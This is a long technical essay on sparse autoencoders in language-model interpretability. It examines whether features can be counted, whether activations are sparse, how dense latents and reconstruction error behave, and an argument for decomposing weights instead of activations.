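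This shows that a count can settle when the features are limited and the penalty is suitable. It is weaker evidence about language models, partly because the measure gives rare latents little weight. Suppose 1,000 latents split the activation equally. If we add a million rare ones that together take 1% of it, the number of effective features rises only from 1,000 to about 1,130. In one layer of Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues counted 21,000 latents that were active at least once, but only 5,600 effective features. The number of effective features could therefore level off while the number of latents kept growing. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, since the absolute numbers depend on the SAE's design.

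### Differences between training runs

A canonical list would also have to be the same after every training run. Two SAEs trained on the same activation vectors start from different random weights and may end with different latents. In the 2024 experiment with colours and shapes, SAEs trained with identical settings learned different directions. Martin-Linares and Ling report that variation between runs remains a problem for Matryoshka SAEs. But Bricken and colleagues found similar features even in different models, so at least some latents are stable.

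The variation implies different counts depending on its cause. Suppose two dictionaries with 100,000 live latents each have 50,000 in common. If each were a random sample from one fixed list of features, we could estimate the list's length the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and count how many marked fish turn up in a second. Half of the second dictionary appears in the first, so the first would hold about half the list, and the full list would have about 200,000 entries. The true number would be higher if both runs were more likely to find common features, as SAEs are.

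But the two dictionaries may also differ because one merged "red" with "triangle" and the other merged "red" with "square". Pooling them would then give a longer list without bringing us closer to the features the network uses.

### Weekdays, temperatures and other continuous variables

A variable that needs more than one dimension can take up many latents. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 places the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. Mistral 7B does the same with days and months. By intervening on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that these models use the circles to calculate with days and months, for example to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

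Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if we can't split it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude can be split the first way, and breeds of dog the second. A circle can't be split either way, because the position along one axis restricts the position along the other, and most points are nonzero on both axes.

An SAE could describe the circle with four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, with two active at most points. But the sparsity penalty favors more latents that each cover a shorter arc. For a circle of radius 1, the L1 penalty of an exact description is highest midway between two neighboring latents, where it is 1.41 with four latents, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. So adding latents keeps lowering the penalty, but by less each time.

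The weekdays need at most seven latents, one for each day. A temperature scale has no such natural limit. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the company describes three ways that an SAE can cover a curved shape, which it produced with artificial data such as spheres, rings and Möbius strips:

- **Compact capture:** a few latents serve as coordinates for the whole shape.
- **Shattering:** every point has its own latent.
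- **Dilution:** a moderate number of latents cover overlapping regions of different sizes.

Goodfire observed dilution in real networks. One temperature latent was labelled as cold weather and its effects, and another, at the opposite end of the curve, as extreme heat and its effects. Each label is accurate, but a list of such labels doesn't show that the latents belong to one scale.

Grouping latents afterwards can reduce their number. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping latents with similar directions, and Goodfire groups latents whose activity is statistically related. Seven latents for the days of the week then become one variable. The number of groups would be closer to the number of variables in the network, though it would still depend on how closely related latents must be to share a group.

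### When do curved shapes use up the dictionary?

The scaling model of Michaud and colleagues shows when this effect stays small and when it takes over. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The frequency of feature i is proportional to i^−(1+α), as before. If the SAE gives nᵢ latents to feature i, the remaining loss on that feature is nᵢ^−β, so a small β means that extra latents go on helping for a long time. The best way to divide n latents follows in a few steps:

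1. The total loss is the sum of pᵢ·nᵢ^−β over all features, where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i.
2. One more latent for feature i lowers the loss by about β·pᵢ·nᵢ^−(1+β). At the best division, this gain is the same for every feature, since otherwise moving a latent would help.
3. It follows that nᵢ is proportional to i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).
4. If β is larger than α, γ is below 1. The sum of i^−γ then grows without limit as we include more features, so the share of the dictionary that goes to any one feature shrinks towards zero. The number of features found grows in proportion to n.
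5. If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a fixed value. The most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary gets, and the number of features found grows only as n^(1/γ).

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, γ is 1.43. The most common feature takes up about a third of the dictionary, and a dictionary 100 times as large represents only 25 times as many features.

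#### Which case are real models in?

Michaud and colleagues could not settle this, because nobody knows α or β for a real network. They tried to estimate α from the frequencies of latents in two SAEs for Gemma. When they ranked the latents by frequency, the frequency fell roughly as rank to the power −0.74 in one SAE and −0.57 in the other, which they read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own model the power is −(1 + α), so these slopes give a negative α, between −0.43 and −0.26, and the wasteful case could not arise. The estimate is weak either way, because if many latents cover one shape, they will have similar frequencies and make the slope flatter than it would be for the features themselves.

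They also estimate α from how quickly language models improve with size, speculatively assuming that each improvement comes from learning rarer features. This gives 0.07 or 0.34, depending on the study. They measured a β of about 0.05 on artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions. With these figures, SAEs would be in the wasteful case, but only narrowly if α is 0.07.

The answer then depends on whether real features resemble those spheres, on which every point was the same distance from the center. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, extra latents stopped helping at about two per dimension. This is probably because each latent has a fixed threshold. A latent that is active within 37 degrees of its direction at a distance of 0.5 is active within 78 degrees at a distance of 2, so it can't cover only a narrow range of directions at every distance.

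Real features seem to vary in strength. In the circles that Engels and colleagues found, the direction with the most variance was an intensity that changed the radius, so the whole shape was closer to a cone. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is another mild case, where ten latents represent a curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for direct signs of crowding. If very many latents cover one simple shape, neighbouring latents should point in almost the same direction. Few latents did so in SAEs for the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the SAE they examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead. Inception-v1, an image network, had a larger share of near-identical latents, but these might just be duplicates.

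This is fair evidence against the extreme case but little evidence either way on the moderate one. Seven latents spaced evenly around a circle have a similarity of only 0.62 to their neighbours, so the test would miss them. Continuous variables therefore probably inflate the count by several latents each, without using up most of the dictionary.

### Smith's objection to cataloguing

Smith, who worked on SAEs himself, argued in 2024 that trying to list every feature was misconceived. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a larger SAE could replace the six latents for single properties with nine for their combinations. The longer list looks more precise but hides the fact that colour and shape are separate variables. With still more latents, the list would end up with one entry for every data point. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a man with a perfect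 memory who gives every number its own name and can't see why this defeats the purpose of a number system.

Smith also did not think that the world comes divided into simple concepts for a network to copy. "Dog" could be one feature or a sum of breeds, and it is unclear whether "dog" or "greyhound" is simpler. Some of a network's variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A researcher who reads only the texts on which such a variable is active would struggle to label it.

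His argument about tacit knowledge applies to the London boroughs. According to Smith, people believe that many features remain undiscovered because a model can state facts for which nobody has found a latent. Such cases imply missing features only if every piece of knowledge has its own direction. A chess program may prefer one move to another because the move did better in a long search through possible continuations, and no part of the program need contain that reason. Similarly, many small mechanisms could together give a network its knowledge of how a knight moves, without any of them representing the rule.

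The objection is strongest against plans to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. It is weaker against using SAEs to find examples of worrying behaviour, as Smith accepts, because an incomplete list can still contain the feature that matters. The objection also doesn't show that existing dictionaries consist mainly of combinations. The latents for earthquakes and rare chemical elements are hard to explain as combinations.

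Smith later reviewed his argument and judged that it had been correct and that he should have stated it more confidently. He thought the strongest version of the view he was attacking had probably always failed because it leads to a regress: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature does the understanding. He regretted not separating that version from a more defensible one, in which networks compute with directions that need not mean anything to people, though he remained sceptical of that one too. He wrote that SAEs had proved more useful for exploration and approximation than for finding a model's true variables.

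Research priorities have moved in the same direction. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly useful work. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's team announced a similar shift in December 2026, from trying to fully explain how networks work to research likely to help with safety within 18 months.

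### The case for large dictionaries

A large SAE dictionary can be useful even if its size means little. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary only has to be trained once to yield millions of directions, and that one or a few prompts are then enough to find the relevant latents. A linear probe needs a new set of examples for each concept, and the researcher has to think of the concept in advance. In a few case studies, they built directions from the same handful of examples they had used to find latents. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most, and in most cases the directions failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where the latents succeeded. This comparison favours SAEs only when examples are few.

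OpenAI's researchers provide the best evidence that larger dictionaries are better. They measured how well a language model works with the reconstructions, how well simple text patterns predict when a latent is active, and how few of the model's outputs change when a latent is switched off. They also tested how well the best single latent could perform each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text. All these measures generally improved as the number of latents increased.

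Classification scores improved with larger dictionaries, which bears on Smith's worry. If a larger dictionary replaced general latents with combinations, no single latent would cover all French text, and the scores should get worse. General latents must therefore survive in the larger dictionaries, at least for properties like those tested. Some of the improvement may come from having more latents to choose from. The researchers also acknowledge that the test assumes we know which features are natural.

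The measure based on text patterns is less reassuring, because a pattern can easily describe a narrow combination, such as one word in one kind of text. Long dictionaries also make it easier to accept a label that is too broad. In an earlier study of neurons, an explanation that covered every use of "stop" scored highly for a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The OpenAI researchers warn that this kind of mistake becomes more serious as latents get sparser and more specific.

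## Are the activations of real models sparse?

A few active directions approximate the activation vectors of real models better than they approximate random noise, so the sparsity assumption is partly true. But some variables are active on a large share of tokens. SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of the activations, and that part may or may not be sparse.

It is hard to test whether activations are sparse, because an SAE returns few active latents by design, even for random inputs. The reconstruction error is more informative, but a large error can mean either that the activation vector isn't sparse or that the SAE has learned the wrong directions.

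The second possibility does occur. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional vectors, each the sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and active count. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent close to the true direction for only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

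An SAE can therefore leave out almost a third of a perfectly sparse vector and reconstruct the rest from the wrong directions. The test is harsh, though, because it uses 20 active features in 100 dimensions, a much higher proportion than researchers usually assume for language models.

### Comparing models with noise

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng and colleagues looked for a number that would be close to k for data with k active features and clearly higher for data without sparse structure. They used an older form of sparse coding instead of an SAE, but with the same kind of loss. Simply counting the nonzero coefficients gave too high a number, so they preferred a normalized loss:

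normalized loss = (squared error + λ · sum of coefficients) / (λ · largest coefficient)

If the reconstruction is perfect, this equals the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest one. Ten features of equal strength give 10. One feature of strength 1 and nine of strength 0.1 give 1.9, because faint features add little. Anything the description leaves out raises the result.

They checked the measure on artificial data with 256 dimensions and 1,024 features. It was close to the true level of sparsity up to a value of about 20, then levelled off. They weighted features by strength, which averaged one half, so a value of 20 corresponds to about 40 active features. The measure can therefore confirm that data are sparse, but it can't distinguish 100 active features from 200. It also gave clearly higher values for three kinds of data without sparse features, including Gaussian noise, where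 each number is drawn independently from a bell curve.

Deng and colleagues then applied it to token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before a model's first layer. In small BERT, TinyStories and GPT models, the values were far below those for Gaussian noise. GPT-2's vector for "season", for example, broke down into directions for broadcast shows, times of year and lengths of time. In four small BERT models, every layer counted as sparse. Sparsity was highest in the embeddings, fell to its lowest in the middle layers and rose again in the last layers. One explanation they offer is that the middle layers detect many properties of the text and the last layers keep only those needed for the prediction.

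Standard Gaussian noise is a weak control for this comparison because it varies equally in all directions, while a model's activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. A layer that stored ten dense variables in ten of its 256 dimensions would also score far below the noise, since ten directions would be enough to describe its activations. Noise with the same variance as the model's vectors in each direction would be a stricter control.

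#### When sparse data look like noise

Deng and colleagues warn that their measures may fail when there are far more features than dimensions, because sparse data then start to look Gaussian. They tested at most eight features per dimension.

The reason is that a method can only find a direction that recurs. Their artificial dataset had 16,384 vectors. If 20 of 1,024 features are active in each vector, each feature appears in about 320 vectors. If 20 of a million features are active, the average feature appears 0.3 times, so most never appear. The vectors then point in all directions about equally, as noise does. A larger dataset helps, but both the dataset and the dictionary have to grow with the number of features.

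This is awkward for a theory that needs millions of features in a layer with a few thousand dimensions. If the theory is right, much of the layer should look like noise under a measure of this kind, so a noise-like result would not refute the theory. A result well below noise might show only that some features are common enough to recur.

### Latents that are active on many tokens

The dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, are the most direct evidence of variables that are not sparse. In the SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, only about 105 latents, or 0.6%, are dense. But because each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, together they account for at least ten of the active latents on an average token. The proportion of dense latents was steady through the middle layers and rose in the last two.

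*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had already reported similar latents in GPT-2 small. The two densest latents were the same no matter how the SAEs were trained. One was active on about 40% of tokens and became more active towards the end of the text. The other was active on about 35% and became more active towards the beginning. A third marked the first token, and another marked repetition. According to the paper, TopK was probably cutting off the lower values of the two position latents, in which case these percentages are too low.

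They also saw pairs of latents with opposite directions, and guessed that training had failed and one latent was cancelling the other's errors. Sun and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that each pair covers the two halves of one line. If so, the number of dense variables may be closer to half the number of dense latents.

#### Are dense latents artefacts?

When Sun and colleagues removed the dense latents' directions and retrained, dense latents almost disappeared, both in dictionaries of 16,384 latents and in dictionaries of 32,768. Longer training alone didn't get rid of them. They appeared early and their number stayed stable.

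Even so, a dense latent may not match any one of the network's variables. Sparsity helps an SAE separate features that seldom occur together, but it helps little with variables that are all active at once, because many different mixtures of them reconstruct the activation vectors equally well. A dense latent could therefore combine a token's position in the sentence with its position in the paragraph.

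#### A variable for confidence

Dense latents track different things at different depths. In the first few layers, many distinguish content words from other words. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10. The paragraph latents did not respond to extra line breaks that the researchers inserted, so they seem to follow real paragraphs. Latents for the current topic appear in the middle layers, and latents that affect the output appear in the last layers.

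In the last layer, about 40% of the dense latents respond to directions that have almost no direct effect on which token comes next. One pair of these latents closely followed the model's uncertainty about the next token. The pair probably affects certainty through the model's rescaling of the activation vector to a standard size before it makes its prediction. A large value along one of these directions shrinks the rest of the vector, which makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the pair, the model became more certain, and the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. Some of the other latents in the group had little effect on certainty, and their role is unknown.

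Confidence, like language, has a value on every token. It is also an example of the kind of variable Smith described, which is a property of the computation and not of the text.

### Networks with random weights

If SAEs find interpretable-looking features in a network that has learned nothing, those features must come from the text, the network's architecture or the SAE. Sam Marks, who suggested testing for this in the discussion of Bushnaq's drawing network, had tried it with Aaron Mueller and David Bau on a version of Pythia-70M with random weights. Most latents were active on more than 10% of tokens and followed no obvious pattern. The most interesting ones responded to a single token, such as "man". Bricken and colleagues likewise found that automatic interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

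In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several versions of these models with random weights. In small models, the trained versions had higher interpretability scores, which fits the early results. But in larger models, the trained and random versions often had similar scores and reconstruction errors.

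They also ran a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it occurred. The scores fell almost to chance, so the SAEs depended on each token having a consistent vector.

#### Why a random network can look sparse

Text is already sparse at the input, because each position holds exactly one of tens of thousands of possible tokens. Multiplying by random weights doesn't destroy this structure. If an activation vector is a sum of features, then for any matrix W

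W·x = z₁·(W·a₁) + z₂·(W·a₂) + … + zₘ·(W·aₘ)

The directions change, but the values z, and therefore the active count, stay the same. A real layer also contains nonlinear steps such as the ReLU, but these don't necessarily remove the sparsity. In Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, even Gaussian noise became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a small random network.

So a sparse description of a trained network's activation vectors may partly describe the text. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that it describes only the text. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. Latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer.

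The sparsity of the text itself also matters. Heap and colleagues point out that SAEs did much better on trained networks than on random ones in an earlier study of chess. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way that many words are. If so, a random network would have less sparsity in its input to carry over to its activations.

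Looking at the computation may be a better way to separate trained from random networks. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured how much each output latent of a computation changes when an input latent changes slightly. Far fewer connections between latents mattered in trained networks than in the same networks with random weights. This held both for ordinary SAEs and for SAEs trained to make the connections sparse. The result is good evidence that training makes these connections sparser, but the layer could still have many latents active at once.

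### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues reversed the test by keeping a trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and making part of the SAE random. One version had fixed random directions in its dictionary, and another had fixed random encoder weights. In a third, training could change the dictionary directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

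The third version came close to an ordinary SAE on every measure. With 160 active latents, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE of the same type. In a separate comparison, it scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual measures don't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features.

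This version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, almost every useful direction is nearly perpendicular to a random one, so training could move each latent a long way towards a useful direction.

The fully random versions are therefore a fairer test, and they did worse on some measures. With fixed random directions, the SAE explained 58% of the variance. It scored about 0.6 on a test of whether one fact could be changed without changing others, compared with about 0.73 for an ordinary SAE. But both SAEs reached 70% accuracy when the researchers used the best single latent to recognize properties such as a text's language or topic. A dictionary with 73,728 latents is likely to contain some that match a given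 property by chance.

Learning the directions improves the reconstruction from 58% to 85%. But a sparse description reaches 58% even with directions that have no meaning in the network, so part of the apparent success of sparse descriptions comes from having a huge dictionary to choose from.

### Each design finds the structure it assumes

The choice of SAE also affects what can count as a feature. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) summarize their paper *Projecting Assumptions*, which examines where in activation space a latent can be active.

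In a ReLU SAE, each latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, as it is in JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold for each latent. Both designs therefore assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others, which is false for a concept surrounded by others on all sides.

In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, so the region where it is active is made up of wedges that spread out from a central point. This suits concepts that differ in direction. But a TopK SAE uses the same number of latents for every input, whether the concept varies along one dimension or twenty.

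The experiments matched this analysis. On artificial clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU latents did poorly at picking out a concept that no flat boundary could separate. TopK SAEs had large errors on concepts whose dimensions outnumbered the latents they could use. Hindupur and colleagues report similar problems in a small language model trained on artificial languages and in an image network.

Their own design, SpaDE, activates each latent according to the distance between the activation vector and a learned point. It can use one latent for a simple concept and many for a complicated one. For some settings, the number of active latents in the artificial data nearly matched the true number of dimensions. But SpaDE also makes an assumption about the data, and works best when concepts form local clusters.

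A measurement of sparsity therefore depends on the SAE's design. A TopK SAE can't show that some inputs have many more active features than others, because it fixes the number of active features per input. If an SAE finds no dense structure, we learn little unless it could have represented such structure.

### The part that SAEs leave out

Dense structure may be hiding in the reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They treat it as a sum of three parts:

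error = dense part + features the SAE hasn't learned + mistakes in the features it has learned

We can't observe these parts separately, so they looked for differences in how predictable the error was.

#### Predicting the size of the error

Suppose an error vector is a sum of perpendicular features, and feature i is either absent or has a fixed strength sᵢ. The vector's squared length is then the sum of sᵢ² over the active features. A linear probe can calculate this exactly if it is the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, because each active feature then adds sᵢ² to the output. No linear probe can do this for Gaussian noise centered on zero, because x and −x are equally likely and have the same length but give opposite outputs.

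In almost all the SAEs Engels and colleagues tested, a linear probe on the activation vector explained 70–95% of the variation in the squared length of the error. It predicted the squared length of the activation vector itself almost perfectly. They see this as support for the view that activation vectors are sums of features. It is weaker support for sparsity, because the calculation works equally well for perpendicular features that are active on half of all inputs.

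#### Predicting the error itself

They also tried to predict the whole error vector with a fixed linear function of the activation vector. The function explained 15% to 72% of the error, depending on the SAE. An SAE that leaves out a predictable part of its input is probably missing whole directions, which could belong to unlearned features or to dense variables.

As dictionaries grew, the predictable part of the error shrank. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant when the number of active latents was fixed, and fell when more latents could be active at once. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part consists mostly of errors the SAE introduces. A slower, more thorough search for the best latents reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part, so a better encoder alone doesn't seem to remove it.

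To test whether the two parts differ, they trained a new SAE on each. The one trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents were slightly easier to interpret. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that the predictable part contains more unlearned features. Both parts worsened the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part is not harmless noise.

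#### Is the remainder dense?

Engels and colleagues estimate the dense part as the predictable error that would remain with an enormous dictionary. Their fitted curve for the total error levels off above the unpredictable part, so some predictable error would remain however large the dictionary became. They tested the method on artificial vectors made from an SAE's own latents, with added noise standing in for a dense part. The estimate had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise. But the method failed on sums of random directions, so it depends on how the features are arranged.

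The estimate also relies on extending a curve far beyond existing SAEs. Very rare features could produce the same result, because an error that falls extremely slowly is hard to distinguish from one that has stopped falling.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* analyzes thinly spread variation and gives a theoretical reason to expect dense structure in the remainder, even if the dictionary contains exactly the right directions. But a description with dense parts doesn't necessarily reconstruct activations better. The region method of Shafran and colleagues, which allows ten dense directions in each region, had a higher reconstruction error than SAEs in every comparison, though this may be only because one region and ten directions are too few.

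Engels and colleagues suggest giving an SAE a small dense channel, meaning a few directions it can use on every input. If this removed most of the persistent error, the part the SAE misses would probably consist of a few dense variables. If it didn't, that part could still be either dense variation over many dimensions or a long tail of rare features.

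## Can a network use broad variables and specific features in the same layer?

One part of a network can read "elephant" from a layer while another part reads "size" from the same layer. If being an elephant partly consists of having a certain size, the two features describe the same piece of the activation vector. There may then be no single list of features that both adds up to the activation vector and contains every variable the network uses. Lucius Bushnaq argues this with another example about animals.

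### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Suppose a language model has a direction for each of 1,000 animals, and all these directions lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of activation space. Fifty attribute directions, such as size, furriness and tail length, span the same subspace, so each animal's direction is a weighted sum of the attribute directions.

In the network that draws giraffes, the later layers use only the attributes. In this network, different circuits (sets of weights that together do one job) use different features. Some circuits read animal directions to retrieve facts about elephants or parrots. Another reads furriness to infer that a furry animal in the room could be a problem for people with allergies. The circuits that read size may also handle houses and economies.

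Every feature in this example is a single number that a linear probe can read. The example violates only the additional assumption that the activation vector is the sum of all the features. Bushnaq thinks many researchers make this assumption without noticing.

A version with two attributes shows the problem. Let size have the direction (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and bear (0.6, 0.8). A text about a bear gives the activation vector (0.6, 0.8), which we can write in two ways:

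- 1·bear
- 0.6·size + 0.8·furriness

Each sum is exact on its own, but adding them together gives (1.2, 1.6), which counts the bear twice. Halving all the values gives 0.5·bear + 0.3·size + 0.4·furriness, which is (0.6, 0.8) again. But the halved values are wrong, because a circuit that reads the bear direction gets 1 rather than 0.5, and a circuit that reads size gets 0.6 rather than 0.3.

We could keep the original values and make the directions half as long instead, but that still wouldn't show what the circuits respond to. Half of the bear circuit's reading of 1 would come from the "bear" entry and half from the two attributes, although the circuit detects only bears.

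Researchers often draw a model's computation as a diagram, with a line from each feature to every circuit that it feeds into. In the full example, the number of lines depends on which features we put in the diagram:

| Features in the diagram | Lines into a circuit that reads "elephant" | Lines into a circuit that reads "size" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50 attributes | 50 | 1 |
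| Both, at half value | 51 | 1,001 |

These counts ignore weak interference between animals. With only animal features, the elephant circuit is easy to understand, but the size circuit has a thousand small inputs that matter only together. A diagram of the size circuit for a single text would look simpler, because only the animals in that text contribute, but it would show different animals for different texts. With only attribute features, the size circuit is simple but the elephant circuit is hard to understand, and using both kinds of feature makes every circuit hard to understand.

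### Are the attributes the real units?

Several people replied that if an elephant is only a sum of attributes, the model has no separate notion of an elephant. The attributes would be the real units, and each animal would be a combination of them, like "red triangle" in an SAE. The model also couldn't distinguish a small, pink, furry elephant with no trunk from a rabbit with the same attributes, because both would have the same activation vector.

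Bushnaq accepts that a model can't set all the attributes of an elephant freely. If all 50 attributes have a rabbit's values, the vector represents a rabbit. But the model can add a few attributes to an animal with little confusion. If an elephant's direction has length 1 and the attributes are perpendicular, a typical attribute contributes about 1/√50, or 0.14. Suppose an ordinary elephant has a size of 0.14, and the model marks it as tiny by subtracting 1 from its size. A circuit that reads "elephant" and a circuit that reads size can both still work, because the first gets 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 and the second gets 0.14 − 1 = −0.86.

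Each further attribute that contradicts an ordinary elephant lowers the elephant reading by another 0.14, so seven of them bring it almost to zero. Bushnaq points out that random directions have a similar limit, of the order of √50. But random overlaps partly cancel, so seven added attributes would typically shift the reading by only 0.37. When animals are made of attributes, an elephant that is unusual in seven ways is always the worst case, because all seven overlaps lower the reading. The objection is therefore right that this arrangement handles strange animals badly, though this might matter little for a model that rarely processes text about them.

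Another objection concerns further training. Suppose the model learns what each animal's name is worth in Scrabble and stores this as a new attribute. Old circuits would still read the old mixture for "elephant", while new circuits would read a mixture that includes the Scrabble score. A tool that labelled both mixtures "elephant" would hide the difference. Bushnaq replies that an ordinary elephant direction can also shift during training while old circuits keep reading the old direction. In either case, a good tool should show two related features.

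He also argues that calling the attributes the real units wouldn't make the model easier to understand. Any network can be described neuron by neuron, but the result is usually unreadable. Similarly, a description in attributes would hide that some circuits respond to one particular mixture.

Bushnaq suggested a variant to meet the objection about identity, in which the animals occupy 100 dimensions, 50 for attributes and 50 for a random label for each animal. An elephant and a rabbit with identical attributes then have different vectors. He thinks the original problem remains, but this depends on what the circuits read. If the elephant circuits read only the label, a single list of 1,000 labels and 50 attributes adds up correctly and contains every variable in use. If they read the label and the usual attributes together, the double counting returns. Training might favor reading both, because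 typical interference between random directions falls from 0.14 in 50 dimensions to 0.10 in 100.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a unit, which no experiment can settle. But researchers could test what a circuit reads by changing an animal's attributes while keeping its label fixed, and checking whether the circuits that store facts about the animal respond less. Bushnaq guesses that real language models work like his example, because they contain a great many circuits and he sees little that would make them all share one set of features.

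### Does it matter where the directions point?

In the animal example, the directions for large animals all point partly the same way, so one circuit can read size from all of them. If the 1,000 directions were random, a size circuit would have to learn each animal's size separately.

Jake Mendel makes a more general form of this argument in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024). If superposition were the only reason that directions overlap, any nearly perpendicular arrangement should work equally well. Mendel tests this with a thought experiment in which someone receives accurate labels for every latent in a perfect SAE, then builds a new activation space with the same features in random positions. The test is whether the new space would be as useful to the model as the original.

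The circle of weekdays suggests that feature labels don't explain everything, because placing the days at random would lose their order. Mendel suspects that there are many other such structures, and that researchers noticed this one because it is flat and easy to plot. If the labels explained everything, two-dimensional maps that put similar SAE directions close together should also look random, but they are full of meaningful groups.

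Superposition can explain some of this if we also consider which features occur together, since that affected how the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues arranged their features. Mendel's post allows for that version too. A later review calls this the post's one mistake, because a full table of correlations contains nearly all the interesting information about the positions. But the numbers in the table would still need explaining, since they would not show whether elephants and rhinos have similar directions because a circuit reads their size or because they appear in similar texts.

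We can't answer that question from activation vectors alone. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives the example of ten neurons that together compute x². The next layer reads only the direction along which the neurons' outputs add up to x². Its weights distinguish this direction from the other nine dimensions, but the activation vectors don't. In the discussion of that post, its authors agreed that this is not a conclusive argument against studying activations.

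### Splitting up the weights

Bushnaq's proposed alternative is to split the network's weights into simple circuits and infer the features from what those circuits read and write. A layer multiplies its activation vector x by a matrix of weights, W. We can write this matrix as a sum of components, each with a direction v that it reads and a direction u that it writes:

W·x = (v₁·x)·u₁ + (v₂·x)·u₂ + …

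One component could read "elephant" and another "size" in the same layer. The components have to add up to the weights, but the directions they read don't have to add up to the activation vector, so using both doesn't count anything twice.

A matrix can be split into components in infinitely many ways, so the methods look for a split in which the network needs only a few components for any one input. This is also a sparsity assumption, but it applies to which components the network uses, not to the values of its variables. For example, every animal has a size, but the network needs a component that reads size only when its prediction depends on size.

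#### From toy networks to a small language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tested the first method of this kind on toy networks with known answers. In networks that stored five features in two dimensions or 40 in ten, the components matched the true directions almost perfectly, with average cosine similarities above 0.99, but the components' strengths were 6–11% too low. The method also separated 100 functions that shared 50 neurons, though some components included part of a second function.

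That method used gradients to estimate which components mattered, and gradients can be misleading. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced this estimate with random removals. A component is unnecessary for an input if removing it, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a stricter version, called VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. A second network predicts which components each token needs. Training then searches for the most damaging way to remove the others, and adjusts the components until even that removal does little harm. About 10,000 components remained in use across 24 weight matrices, and each token needed 205 of them on average.

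The removal test discourages the kind of splitting that SAEs reward. Suppose the method replaced one size component with a thousand, one for each animal's size, and marked only the elephant version as needed for a text about elephants. The test can leave any of the other 999 switched on, and their contributions would make the output wrong.

VPD can also find components that the model uses on nearly every token. Two components in the second layer make the model attend to recent tokens, and it needs one on 97% of tokens and the other on almost 100%. But in a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of its authors conceded that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all of them were in use on every token. SAEs have the same problem with variables.

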